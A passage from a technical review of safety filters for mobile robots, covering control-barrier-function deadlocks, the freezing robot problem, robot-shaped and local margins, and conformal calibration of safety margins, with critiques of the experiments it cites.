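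Adding the margin to the braking distance in the barrier function avoids this, unless the obstacle appears late or the margin grows while the robot is moving.

Two safety conditions can also conflict, however strong the motors are. If a robot stands in the 0.9 m door with a margin of 0.2 m, the condition for the left post requires it to move right, while the condition for the right post requires it to move left. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives sufficient conditions for a filter with several barrier functions to have a permitted command. A robot that fails these conditions may still have one.

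### The filter cancels the command to the goal

Suppose the goal lies behind a flat wall, and the policy always commands a velocity straight towards the goal. At the wall, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the wall, so the robot slides sideways until it is directly opposite the goal. There the whole command points into the wall, so the filter reduces it to zero and the robot stops, even if the wall ends a metre away. Standing still solves the quadratic program, so the software reports no error. Control theorists call this point an undesired equilibrium.

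The shape of the obstacle determines how serious this is. At a round post, the robot stops only if it arrives exactly opposite the goal, and even a slight deviation to either side takes it around the post. At the flat wall, a robot that deviates to either side returns to the same point. Margins can make round posts trap the robot as the wall does, if two posts stand so close together that their margins overlap and form a notch.

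At the wall, a smaller margin only makes the robot stop closer to it. Changing how early the filter intervenes doesn't help either, because the barrier condition rules out all forward motion at the edge of the safe set.

*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all such points for controllers that combine goal-seeking and safety in one quadratic program. Its modified program removes the undesired equilibria inside the safe set and those on its edge where the command has no direct effect on the barrier function. This does not cover the wall example, because the command there directly changes the distance to the wall. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* also analyses cases in which the robot keeps moving but makes no progress, either because it repeats the same loop forever (a limit cycle) or because its path leads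 away without end.

*Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (Bahati, Bena and Ames, 2025) describes such deadlocks as a limitation of all safety filters that do not predict ahead. The paper's filter uses a barrier function calculated by solving Poisson's equation on a map of the free space. The function is zero at every obstacle and rises smoothly in between, and the designer can choose how steeply it rises at each obstacle.

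In a simulation with the same steepness everywhere, some paths ended in a deadlock. Using different values for different obstacles avoided this by bending the robot's path before it reached the deadlock, but the right values depend on the scene. With the filter, a real four-legged robot also walked to a fixed goal from three starting points without leaving the safe set.

### The freezing robot problem

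Trautman and Krause (2010) named the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. When a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. The obvious explanation was growing uncertainty about where people will be. The planner predicts each person's path separately and avoids everywhere that person might be. These areas expand the further ahead it predicts, until together they block the whole room.

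Trautman and Krause concluded that uncertainty about where people will walk has little to do with why robots freeze. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains that more precise predictions help in a sparse crowd, but a robot can freeze even if it knows in advance exactly where each person will walk. If several people approach shoulder to shoulder, leaving no gap, the planner sends the robot around the whole group. In one run in a cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way.

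The gap formula leads to the same conclusion. If people leave 0.4 m between them and the robot is 0.6 m wide, the largest permissible margin is −0.1 m, so even a margin of zero is too large. The robot can pass only if the people move apart, which they normally do for one another. Trautman therefore predicted how the robot and the people would move together, so that the planner could account for both sides making room.

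He tested this in 488 runs in a university dining hall at peak hours. At densities approaching one person per square metre, the best version of the joint model did about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. A planner that predicted people separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simple reactive planner was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

This improvement depends on people stepping aside. The joint model treats it as unlikely that someone won't, while a worst-case tube covers that case. *Frozone* (2020) avoids the assumption by predicting where pedestrians could trap the robot and steering around that zone. It aims to reduce freezing at up to one person per square metre, and acknowledges that preventing freezing completely in denser crowds is difficult without cooperation.

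Crowds can also enlarge the margin that covers the robot's uncertainty about its own position. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) notes that people may block the robot's view of every landmark it uses to locate itself.

### Margins shaped like the robot

A circle around a long, narrow robot must be at least as wide as the robot is long, so it keeps far too much space free at the sides. In *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments*, Sankaranarayanan, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested the difference this makes on Spot, a four-legged robot, in an underground corridor. Spot's laser scanner (lidar) records obstacles as a cloud of points, and the filter keeps the robot clear of every point within 3.5 m.

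They first required a distance of 0.8 m between the robot's centre and each point. The robot would have fitted between a door and a misplaced object near it, but the forbidden circles around the points overlapped and closed the gap. The planner had also placed the next target inside the forbidden area, so the robot deadlocked as the policy's command pointed towards the target and the filter pushed the robot back.

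They then replaced the circle with an ellipse that turns with the robot and extends 0.9 m to the front and back and 0.45 m to each side. The robot passed through the gap. When the robot walks straight ahead, the narrowest gap it can pass through shrinks from 1.6 m to 0.9 m, and the clearance at its front and back increases by 0.1 m.

The test consisted of one run of each kind, with no success rates reported. The planner also helped in the second run by moving its target whenever the robot came close enough. The designers still chose the margin by hand for each place, and in a wider corridor they extended the ellipse to 0.6 m on each side.

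The filter also requires more clearance than the ellipse alone. It combines all the lidar points into one barrier function with a soft minimum, whose value falls as more points come equally close. With the published settings, 100 equally near points effectively enlarge the ellipse by about 26%. This raises the narrowest gap the robot can pass through from 0.9 m to about 1.14 m.

Cars benefit from a similar change. Suppose two cars, each 5 m long and 2 m wide, pass each other with their centres 3.5 m apart. A circle that covers a whole car has a radius of about 2.7 m, so the two circles overlap even though the cars are 1.5 m apart. *PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) instead uses a capsule, which covers every point within half the car's width of a line along its middle. The capsules are 1.5 m apart, the same as the cars. However, their rounded ends extend 1 m beyond the bumpers, so two cars 2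 m apart in a queue count as touching.

Ku and Lyu built the capsule into a planner that generates paths in repeated steps and corrects the car's speed at each step. They tested it on 68 simulated traffic scenes in which the original planner always crashed. The collision rate fell to about 10%, compared with 74% to 89% for other safety methods. They did not test the same planner with circles, so the results do not show how much the capsule contributed.

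The standard version of the filter considers only vehicles that come close to the car's predicted path. When the filter considered every vehicle, the overall driving score fell from 0.59 to 0.47, and the collision rate rose slightly, from 10.3% to 11.8%. The extra margins, for instance around cars in the oncoming lane, reduced mobility without making the car safer.

### A planner above the filter

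Bahati and colleagues note that engineers usually prevent undesired equilibria by adding a navigation layer, which keeps the robot out of the places where they occur. In the wall example, a planner would first send the robot to a point beside the end of the wall and then to the goal, so the filter would hardly have to change the command. In the steering tests described earlier, the robot rarely reached the goal when the filter corrected a whole path without choosing a new route.

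The planner's margin also needs to be at least as large as the filter's. At the 0.9 m door, a planner with a margin of 0.1 m plans a path through, but a filter with a margin of 0.2 m blocks it. The planner then keeps sending the robot to the door, where the filter stops it. With a margin of at least 0.2 m, the planner would rule out the door in advance and could choose another route.

A planner cannot help if the robot is wrong about where it is. In another test by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, the robot's position estimate jumped by more than 100 m because one stretch of tunnel looked like another. The filter still worked because it uses only the current lidar scan. The robot moved safely along the wall and through a doorway, but it was heading for the wrong place.

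### Detecting and breaking a deadlock

Two robots that reach a doorway at the same time can block each other even if the doorway is wide enough for either one alone. *LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) detects this from the robots' positions and velocities. It calculates the angle between the line connecting the robots and their relative velocity. An angle near zero means the robots will meet if neither changes speed. If the angle is below 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), one of them slows down. The printed formula has a sign error, so it gives 180 degrees instead of zero for two robots approaching head-on.

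The necessary change in speed follows from a simple calculation. If both robots are a distance D from the crossing point and each has length l, the first must travel D + l to clear the point before the second has travelled D. It must therefore be faster by a factor of

1 + l/D.

When the robots are one length away, the factor is 2, the value *LIVEPOINT* uses. At four lengths it would be 1.25, so early detection allows a gentler correction. Each robot keeps to its path and changes only its speed.

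Chen and Chandra ran 50 simulations per method and scene, each with two quadrotors:

| Method | Doorway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| LIVEPOINT | 50 successes | 50 successes |
| LIVEPOINT without the speed change | 50 collisions | 50 collisions |
| Model predictive control with barrier functions | 50 collisions | 50 deadlocks |
| ORCA, a reactive method | 50 collisions | 50 collisions |
| MPNet, a learned planner | 50 collisions | 50 collisions |

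The speed change matters, but in this comparison it prevented collisions. Only one of the other methods deadlocked, and only at the intersection. In each condition, all 50 runs ended the same way, so they may be little more than repetitions of one run.

The doorway experiment did not test a large margin either. The doorway was 0.3 m wide and the robots were 0.2 m wide, leaving room for a margin of 0.05 m on each side. The filter's default distance of 0.1 m from a robot's centre equals the robot's radius, so it adds no margin. The robots succeeded, but the second arrived 28% later than the first at the doorway and 50% later at the intersection.

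In *FORMULA*, Xie, Zhan and Chin (2026) address deadlocks among robots moving in formation. They report that in narrow passages the safety conditions can leave a robot with a command near zero or no command at all. When a robot has nearly stopped and the safety penalty dominates, their software shifts the robot's target position in the formation. This gives the robot a new direction, and the filter still checks the resulting command. As printed, the test detects a deadlock only if the speed is exactly zero and two cost values are exactly equal, so a working version needs some tolerance.

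The evidence that this resolves deadlocks is one simulated example in which four robots crossed an intersection. Xie and colleagues don't report how many deadlocks occurred with and without the method. In separate tests with two, four and eight followers, the robots kept the required distances in 86%, 79% and 72% of time steps. These results were better than those of all three competing methods, but each figure comes from a single run.

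### What the measures of mobility miss

A robot can lose much of its mobility without stopping. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that the freezing robot problem should include overcautious movement, such as a driverless car creeping across an intersection. It cites one study in which performance fell by a factor of three between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not literally freeze until the density reached 0.55. A test that counts only complete stops would have shown no problem at the lower densities.

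The other common measures have gaps of their own:

| Measure | Where used | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that reach the goal | *LIVEPOINT* | Delays within the time limit |
| Number of deadlocks | *LIVEPOINT* | Deadlocks that a collision prevented by ending the run first |
| Time to the goal | *LIVEPOINT* | Failed runs, which have no arrival time |
| Speed through the gap | *LIVEPOINT* | Whether the robot crashes |
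| Distance from the planned formation | *FORMULA* | Whether the group reaches its goal |
| Combined driving score | *PC-Diffuser* | Whether a low score comes from caution or from crashes |

A single measure can be misleading. At the doorway, the robots using ORCA averaged about 1.4 units per second, compared with 1.0 and 0.3 for the two *LIVEPOINT* robots, but every ORCA run ended in a collision. *PC-Diffuser*'s driving score combines progress, comfort and safety, but it penalises only collisions that are the car's fault. A car that stops unnecessarily and gets hit from behind may therefore lose points only for lack of progress.

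To count deadlocks, an evaluator must also know that a safe path existed. One always exists in *LIVEPOINT*'s two scenes, because the robots can pass one after the other. In a crowd or in traffic, an evaluator would have to search each recorded scene for a path that leaves enough clearance for the robot's real errors. Without that search, the count includes stops that were correct.

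## Do local margins let the robot move again, and at what cost in safety?

A margin calculated from the worst values anywhere in the workspace can stop the robot from passing through a doorway, even where the position estimate is good and the barrier function changes slowly. A local margin uses only values from the robot's surroundings. This need not make the robot less safe, because a valid local Lipschitz constant gives full protection while the robot stays in the region where that constant applies.

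It is easy to prove that local constants can reduce the margin needed to cover the time between two commands. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) calculates this margin from Lipschitz constants over the states the robot can reach before its next command, which makes the filter less conservative than global constants do. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) does the same with the barrier function's curvature. If each command lasts T seconds and the barrier value can accelerate downwards by at most η, the filter needs a margin of T · η/2 on the barrier's rate of change. For T = 0.1 s and η = 0.4 m/s² near the robot, the margin is 2 cm/s. If η reaches 4 m/s² elsewhere in the safe set, a global margin would be 20 cm/s.

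Both results require valid bounds for the reachable states. The robot is less safe when engineers estimate these bounds from samples or lower them to get it moving.

### Three changes to a worst-case margin

*Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, uses local margins to free robots that get stuck in narrow passages. All its experiments were run in simulation. The method, CALM-CBF, starts from the measurement-robust barrier condition that Cosner and colleagues also used, whose margin is (L₁ + L₃ + L₂‖u‖) · ε. The baseline uses one error bound ε and one set of constants for the whole workspace.

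CALM-CBF first lets ε vary with location. The simulated robot estimates its position from fixed beacons. The standard deviation of the position error, σ, is low where several beacons are nearby and rises to a maximum elsewhere. Since the true position is unknown, the software takes the largest σ around the estimated position and sets ε to three times that value.

The constants also become local, using the grid-cell method described earlier. Before the robot sets off, the software samples the slopes in each cell. During the run, it finds the cells the robot could reach within two control steps, takes a chosen percentile of the slopes in each, and uses the largest of these values. The 100th percentile is the steepest sampled slope, while the 90th ignores the steepest tenth.

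Finally, a supervisor changes the percentile while the robot moves, using a list of levels that each have a percentile and a speed limit. If the robot makes little progress and the estimated barrier value is below 2 cm, the supervisor switches down one level, which reduces the margin and the permitted speed. It switches back up once the robot is making good progress and the barrier value exceeds 6 cm. By default, it stays at each level for at least 0.1 seconds.

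### Results in the gap and clutter worlds

Van Dolderen compared three controllers: the baseline, a version with only the local error bound, and the full method. Each controller had three runs with different random seeds in each of two environments, 18 runs in total. The gap world has six openings from 1.75 to 2.50 m wide, and the other world is densely cluttered with fixed obstacles. The robot is a 1 m square, but the filter uses its diagonal of 1.414 m as its width. By the gap formula, the largest margin that lets the robot through is therefore 0.168 m at the narrowest opening and 0.543 m at the widest.

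The table gives the extra clearance, the width of the opening where the robot got stuck minus the robot's diagonal:

| Controller | Gap world | Clutter | Reached the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global margin | 0.97 m | 1.08 m | No |
| Local error bound only | 0.45 m | 0.41 m | No |
| Full CALM-CBF | 0.34 m | 0.34 m | Yes |

The thesis's abstract reports this as a reduction in conservatism of up to 68.5%. But the measure is meant for a robot that gets stuck, and the full method did not get stuck in these runs. In the gap world, 0.34 m is the spare width of the narrowest opening (1.75 − 1.414 m), and the robot might have passed through a narrower one.

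The local error bound accounts for most of the reduction: 0.52 of the 0.63 m in the gap world and 0.67 of the 0.74 m in clutter. The worst-case safety proof still holds as long as the local error bound is valid. But with this change alone, the robot still got stuck, apparently at the narrowest opening in the gap world.

The other two changes got the robot to the goal, but van Dolderen tested them only together. No run combined the local constants with a percentile fixed at 100, so the results don't show whether local constants alone would have been enough or whether the robot also needed the riskier low percentiles.

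None of the 18 runs ended in a collision, but the full method's six runs are too few to show much about safety. They are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 39%. Treating the robot's diagonal as its width also adds a hidden margin. A square robot that drives straight through the narrowest opening has 0.375 m of space on each side, more than twice the 0.168 m that the filter counts.

Another 32 runs in the gap world, all with the same seed, varied the supervisor's settings. Raising the minimum time at each level from one control step (0.02 seconds) to 100 steps reduced the number of level changes from 56 to 5. It also increased the time to the goal from 35.0 to 43.7 seconds and lowered the average percentile from 93.6 to 85.5. The robot stayed at low levels for longer, so it was both slower and less protected. Changing the thresholds for progress and barrier value had much less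 effect, and the time to the goal stayed between 34.4 and 35.7 seconds.

Noise had a much larger effect. The robot reached the goal with a ceiling of 0.10 m on σ, but stopped with ceilings of 0.15 m and 0.20 m, where the extra clearance was 0.51 m and 0.65 m respectively. Some of these stops may have been correct, because at a ceiling of 0.15 m the error radius can reach 0.45 m, while the narrowest opening leaves only 0.168 m on each side of the modelled robot. Van Dolderen calls the stops deadlocks because the planned path was free of obstacles, which is true for a robot that knows its position.

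If the position error can exceed 0.168 m, it is impossible to prove, with any Lipschitz constant, that the modelled robot will pass safely through the narrowest opening. A three-sigma radius of 0.168 m corresponds to a σ of 0.056 m, and σ in the gap world ranges from about 0.04 to 0.10 m, so a proof is possible only if the beacons cover the opening well. Lowering the percentile reduces the calculated margin but not the position error.

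### Do the local constants keep the guarantee?

According to the thesis, CALM-CBF recovers the worst-case guarantee when the percentile is 100. This holds only if the steepest sampled slope in each cell is at least as large as the true constant there, and samples can miss the steepest stretch. In these simulations, engineers could avoid the problem by calculating the slopes from the obstacles' formulas, but a real robot that builds its barrier function from sensor data may not have them.

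The guarantee also requires the selected cells to contain every position where the robot might be, but the software selects cells by how far the robot can move in two control steps. At 50 steps per second and 1 m/s, that is 4 cm, while the error radius can reach 30 cm. If the cells are small, the robot may be in one that the software left out. Including every cell within the error radius would be safer, but it could make the constants larger and close some gaps again.

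Van Dolderen argues that the method does not underestimate the constants, because raising the percentile never lowers the result. That makes a higher percentile at least as cautious as a lower one, but both could still underestimate the constants.

Using any percentile below 100 gives up the worst-case proof and doesn't provide a probability of collision either. At the 90th percentile, a tenth of the sampled slopes in a cell are steeper than the constant, but the chance of a collision could be much lower or higher than 10%, depending on where those slopes are. If the barrier function is the distance to a round post, the direction that leads away from the post changes fastest right beside it. The slopes discarded when setting L₂, the constant that covers this change, then tend to come from the positions nearest to a collision.

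### What three standard deviations cover

The thesis describes the three-sigma radius as a 99.7% confidence bound. That figure is correct for an error along a line. In a plane, the robot can be off in two directions at once. If the errors in both directions are independent and normally distributed with the same σ, the probability of staying within a radius r is

1 − exp(−r²/(2σ²)).

A radius of r = 3σ covers about 98.9% of errors, so errors outside it are roughly four times as common as the thesis assumes. Covering 99.7% would take a radius of about 3.4σ.

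The probability also applies to only one estimate, and a run of 35 seconds at 50 steps per second uses 1,750. At 98.9% each, about 19 errors would fall outside the radius, and a run with none outside would be extremely unlikely. At 99.7% each, the chance of such a run would still be below 1%. For a 99.7% chance that all 1,750 errors stay inside, the radius would have to be about 5.2σ. Even at the lowest noise in the gap world, that is 0.21 m, which is too large for the narrowest opening.

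These calculations overstate the danger in the simulation. The software uses the largest σ nearby, which makes the radius larger than necessary in many places. An error outside the radius does harm only if the robot is close to an obstacle and the error is in the wrong direction. The simulation also draws a new, independent error at every step, so a bad estimate affects only 0.02 seconds of motion.

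Real position errors often last much longer. The four-legged robot in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) consistently underestimated the distance it had walked, by up to 18%. Such an error grows as the robot walks and pushes it towards the same side of an obstacle at every step. CALM-CBF's simulations did not include errors of this kind.

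### Does driving slowly make up for a smaller margin?

The supervisor reduces the margin when the robot is stuck and its clearance is smallest, which leaves the least room for error. A stall does not necessarily mean that the margin was too large. The supervisor would still lower the percentile if an opening were 1.40 m wide, slightly less than the robot's modelled width. Its thresholds of 2 and 6 cm are also only 4 cm apart, while the position noise has a standard deviation of at least about 4 cm, so noise may cause some of the level changes.

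The thesis's answer to this risk is the speed limit. To see how much it helps, suppose that a lower percentile makes the three constants too small by ΔL₁, ΔL₂ and ΔL₃. The missing margin is then

(ΔL₁ + ΔL₃) · ε + ΔL₂ · ε · ‖u‖.

A lower speed shrinks only the second term. If L₃ should be 2 per second but the percentile gives 1.5, and ε is 0.15 m, the filter's margin is 7.5 cm/s too small at any speed. The filter could then let the robot approach an obstacle that much faster than the barrier condition allows at its true position. A speed limit of 5 cm/s would slow the approach, but the robot could still touch the obstacle.

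Driving slowly makes an impact gentler and gives a bumper or short-range sensor more time to stop the robot. The robot also gets more estimates per metre, whose errors partly cancel if they are independent from step to step, but not if the error is constant. The speed limit therefore reduces the consequences of a mistake more reliably than its probability. The thesis has no formula for the speed that would compensate for a given percentile, so the designer chooses both by hand.

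### Do other studies agree?

Other recent studies also find that local or adaptive margins make robots faster, and some measure more precisely how much safety is lost. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) gives the closest comparison of uniform and local bounds. Its filter starts with a margin known to be large enough and reduces it only after collecting evidence. At every step, the filter measures how far the barrier value fell below the model's prediction. Each candidate margin has a score that rises when this shortfall stays within the margin and drops sharply when it doesn't. In one example, the score is multiplied by 1.05 or 0.55 at each step and must reach 20, which takes 62 steps in a row with the shortfall inside the margin.

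A high score shows that the risk of exceeding the margin was low earlier. The robot has moved since then, so the filter uses Lipschitz constants to bound how much the risk may have grown with the change in state and command. The filter uses the smaller margin only if this bound is within an allowance. In the main test, the scores had to show a risk below 25% and the limit on risk was 30%, which left an allowance of five percentage points.

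Trakas and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a maze, with 200 runs per filter:

| Filter | Average margin, share of maximum | Average time | Steps that violated the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum margin | 100% | 54.4 s | 0.0% |
| Adaptive, uniform bounds | 97% | 54.4 s | 0.1% |
| Adaptive, local bounds | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% |
| No margin | 0% | 48.7 s | 24.9% |

With uniform bounds, the calculated growth in risk rarely stayed within the allowance, so the filter hardly ever reduced the margin. With local bounds, which account for nearby obstacles and the size of the candidate margin, the robot recovered more than half of the time it had lost under the maximum margin. The local bounds also led to far more violations. In a violation, the barrier value falls faster than the condition allows, but the robot does not necessarily collide with anything.

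How much local margins help depends on the settings. When Trakas and colleagues doubled the allowance to ten percentage points by requiring stronger evidence, the average margin fell to 82% with uniform bounds and rose to 61% with local ones. The difference in time between the two shrank from 3.1 to 1.4 seconds.

Their guarantee is more explicit than CALM-CBF's. In the main test, there is at least an 80% chance that the risk of a violation stays at or below 30% at every step of the run. The simulations were consistent with this, but the guarantee says little about a whole trip. For a run of T steps, the probability of leaving the safe set is at most

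0.2 + 1 − 0.7^(T − n₀),

where n₀ is the number of steps before the filter can first reduce the margin. Five steps later, this bound already exceeds 100%. The true probability may be far lower, but the theorem cannot show that. The method also assumes that engineers know a safe maximum margin and the constants that limit the growth in risk.

In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) adapt the margin to the controller's sensitivity around the current estimate, instead of using a bound over a whole set of states. Their software samples positions within the error radius, calculates the command for each and finds the largest difference from the present command. It then chooses the margin's parameters to minimize possible intrusions into the unsafe area. The researchers report better overall performance on a real tracked vehicle than with earlier filters,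 but acknowledge that the sampling is only an approximation.

Rober and colleagues tested this filter against others on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past a round obstacle. Each run had a constant estimation error, drawn at random up to a limit, and each filter had 1,000 runs per limit:

| Filter | Unsafe runs, error limit 0.1 | Unsafe runs, error limit 0.3 | Time to goal, error limit 0.3 |
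|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.1% | 17.7% | 4.50 s |
| Fixed parameters, low | 0% | 15.5% | 4.51 s |
| Fixed parameters, high | 0% | 3.8% | 4.54 s |
| Adapted from local samples | 0% | 15.7% | 4.51 s |
| Worst case within the error limit | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s |

The locally sampled margin worked well for small errors, but for large ones it was hardly safer than no margin. The filter in the fifth row is also local, but it searches all states within the error limit for the worst value of the terms that don't depend on the command. It added only 0.08 seconds to the flight. Its remaining weakness is that it evaluates the command's effect only at the estimated state, but engineers can check afterwards whether the chosen command leaves enough slack to compensate.

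This test used a single obstacle in open space, so there was no gap for a worst-case local margin to close, and the test cannot show whether such a margin avoids deadlock. A filter that also covered the command's effect at every possible state kept the robot safe in all runs, but the robot failed to reach the goal in time in 2% to 3% of them. In a simpler simulation with this filter, the robot often had trouble choosing which side of the obstacle to pass.

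The learned margin has no formal guarantee. Rober and colleagues trained a network to copy the worst-case margin, then let it shrink wherever simulated runs had room to spare. On the four-legged robot, with 15 cm of added position error, all ten runs with this margin were safe, compared with seven of ten without a margin, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

A learned margin can also have a lower limit. *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation* (2026) tested one on a humanoid robot in increasingly narrow passages. When the robot's minimum safe width was 90% of the passage's width, the software did not reduce the margin any further and the robot did not go through. In CALM-CBF's narrowest opening, that share is 81%. CALM-CBF's lowest percentile also limits how far the margin can shrink, but it is a percentile of slopes, so it does not guarantee any particular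 distance from an obstacle.

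## Can the margin be set from observed errors?

The margins described so far come from a bound on the error or from an assumed noise level. An engineer can instead record the errors on past runs and use one of the largest as the margin. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for doing this with a stated probability that the margin will be large enough. In its basic form, it doesn't require a Lipschitz constant or normally distributed errors.

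### A margin from past runs

Suppose the delivery robot in the hospital corridor predicts where people will walk. On each of 19 runs, the engineer records the largest distance between a person's predicted and actual positions. The margin is the 18th smallest of these distances, say 31 cm. If the next run resembles the earlier ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are ranked, so it stays within the margin with a probability of at least 18 in 20, or 90%. This probability applies to the whole run because each recorded error is the largest of its run. For n runs and an allowed failure rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

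This probability, called the coverage, is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineer might have recorded. A set with unusually small errors gives too small a margin. With 19 runs, there is a 42% chance that the true coverage is below 90%.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use a stricter rule that reaches the target with a chosen confidence of 1 − δ. They first reduce α by

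√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the margin is then the 198th smallest of 200 errors or the 939th smallest of 1,000. With 10,000 runs, it would be close to the 91st percentile. More data therefore allow a smaller margin, but it can't fall much below the 90th percentile of the errors unless a better predictor makes the errors themselves smaller.

The rule needs at least 150 runs for 90% coverage and about 15,000 for 99%. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses an exact formula that would need only 29 runs for 90% and 299 for 99%.

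### A new margin changes the errors

The old errors are a valid guide only if the robot keeps behaving as it did when the engineer recorded them. Suppose it starts with a wide margin and stays far from people, so they walk straight on. The recorded prediction errors are small, so the engineer reduces the margin. The robot now passes closer, people swerve to avoid it, and the errors grow. Binny and Dixit call this an *endogenous distribution shift*, meaning that the robot's own new behaviour changes the data.

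*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, with no people nearby, in which a calibrated margin makes a safe system unsafe. The state x can be read as a robot's distance from a wall. The model predicts that a positive command moves the robot away from the wall, but it actually moves the robot towards the wall. During calibration, the robot always receives the command −0.3 and moves away safely. The model's error in these runs gives a margin of 1.34.

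A barrier filter with this margin requires a positive command large enough to outweigh an error of 1.34. That command drives the robot into the wall in every run. The model's error is now at least 2.5, because it grows with the size of the command. A simple test would reveal a fault as extreme as a reversed command, but the example shows that good coverage under one controller does not guarantee good coverage under another.

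### Enlarging the margin in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2025) divide operation into *episodes*, batches of runs with the same margin. After each episode, the software calculates the conformal margin q from the new errors, then adds an allowance for how much people's reactions could change under the next plan.

The allowance depends on five Lipschitz constants. L_xx and L_xu limit how strongly the robot's next state depends on its present state and command. L_yy, L_yx and L_yu limit how strongly a person's next state depends on their own present state, the robot's state and the robot's command. If no command changes by more than 1 unit, the robot's path shifts by at most

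A = L_xu · (1 + L_xx + … + L_xx^(T−1))

over T steps, and the person's path shifts by at most

β = (L_yx · A + L_yu) · (1 + L_yy + … + L_yy^(T−1)).

The next margin r′ must therefore satisfy

r′ ≥ q + β · (largest change in any command).

This rule is circular, because the new commands depend on the new margin. One solution is to try different margins, plan with each and keep the smallest that satisfies the rule. If q is no larger than the current margin r, keeping r satisfies the rule, because the commands don't change.

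A faster solution uses another Lipschitz constant, L_U, which limits how much the planner's commands change when the margin changes. With κ = β · L_U and κ below 1, the smallest permitted margin is

(q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r, and (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

Suppose the present margin is 2 m, the errors give q = 1.2 m and κ is 0.25. The next margin is then 1.36 m, which is q plus 16 cm to cover the reactions to a margin 64 cm smaller. As the margin settles, successive plans become more alike and this allowance shrinks towards zero.

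If the first margin is valid and the planner finds a permissible path, every later episode keeps the 90% guarantee, whether or not the margins converge. The proof of convergence requires κ to be below 1/3. Apart from sampling error, each episode multiplies the margin's distance from its final value by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is 0.67 for κ = 0.25 but 3 for κ = 0.6. While the margin is shrinking, the factor is only 2κ/(1 + κ), so the margin can settle in practice even when the general proof doesn't apply.

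Binny and Dixit also recalibrate after each change but add no allowance, so their guarantee applies only once the behaviour has settled. They prove convergence if the product of two Lipschitz constants is below 1. One constant limits how much the margin changes when the trajectories change, and the other limits how much the trajectories change when the margin changes. In simulations with two and three interacting agents, success rates were up to 9.6% better than with other conformal methods.

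Both analyses assume that the planned path changes gradually with the margin. But a car that passes in front of a pedestrian with a margin of 1 m may pass behind them with a margin of 1.1 m, and no useful L_U bounds such a jump. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive L_U for convex planning problems, in which a path halfway between two permissible paths is also permissible. Planning around a person doesn't meet this condition, because a path halfway between two that pass on opposite sides can run into the person.

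### A pedestrian and five drones

In the first simulation, a car had to reach a goal within five seconds while a pedestrian walked towards the car and stepped aside as it came near. By design, the predictor did not account for the stepping aside. The car had to stay at least 0.8 m plus the margin away from the pedestrian, and each episode had 1,000 runs.

With the allowance, the margin settled at about 0.78 m, and the runs met the 90% target for both coverage and safety. The planner's cost, which depends mainly on the final distance to the goal, fell from its starting value. Two methods that calibrated only once used margins of about 0.54 m and had lower costs, but their coverage fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating without the allowance also gave almost no coverage in the early episodes, though coverage recovered later.

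The car can avoid hitting the pedestrian even when coverage is low. The simulated pedestrian always steps away from the car, so most of the error the margin failed to cover was probably in the safe direction. A pedestrian who hesitates and turns back into the car's path would be a harder test.

The guarantee also allows the car to come too close in up to 100 of every 1,000 runs, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street. Each episode's guarantee has a 5% chance of being invalid. Over 20 episodes these chances add up to 100%, so the theory does not ensure that all 20 hold.

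The second simulation had one drone flying among five others. The first margin was 8 m, and the first 200 runs gave q = 1.31 m. With κ set to 0.6, the next margin was

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m.

After five updates, the margin was 1.02 m. The reward for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, more than with any other method, including two that kept a fixed margin of 1.31 m. The update rule therefore improved mobility, but only after several episodes with a wider margin than the fixed one.

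All four methods were safe in every test run, so this experiment gives little evidence of how the allowance affects safety. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves and hardly changed their behaviour. The value of 0.6 is also above the limit of 1/3 in the convergence proof.

### The same rule in a safety filter

The 2026 paper applies the rule to barrier filters and to controllers that stabilise a system. Here the recorded error is the largest difference during a run between the state's true rate of change and the model's prediction. For a robot approaching a wall at speed u, a margin of r changes the earlier barrier condition from u ≤ 2h to u ≤ 2h − r. If r is 10 cm per second, the robot stops 5 cm from the wall.

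The next margin must again cover q plus the largest possible change in the error under the new controller. A different command changes the error directly and also takes the robot to places where the model may be less accurate. The constant β combines both effects. Unlike the method for pedestrians, this one can start with an unsafe margin, because the guarantee applies from the next episode onwards.

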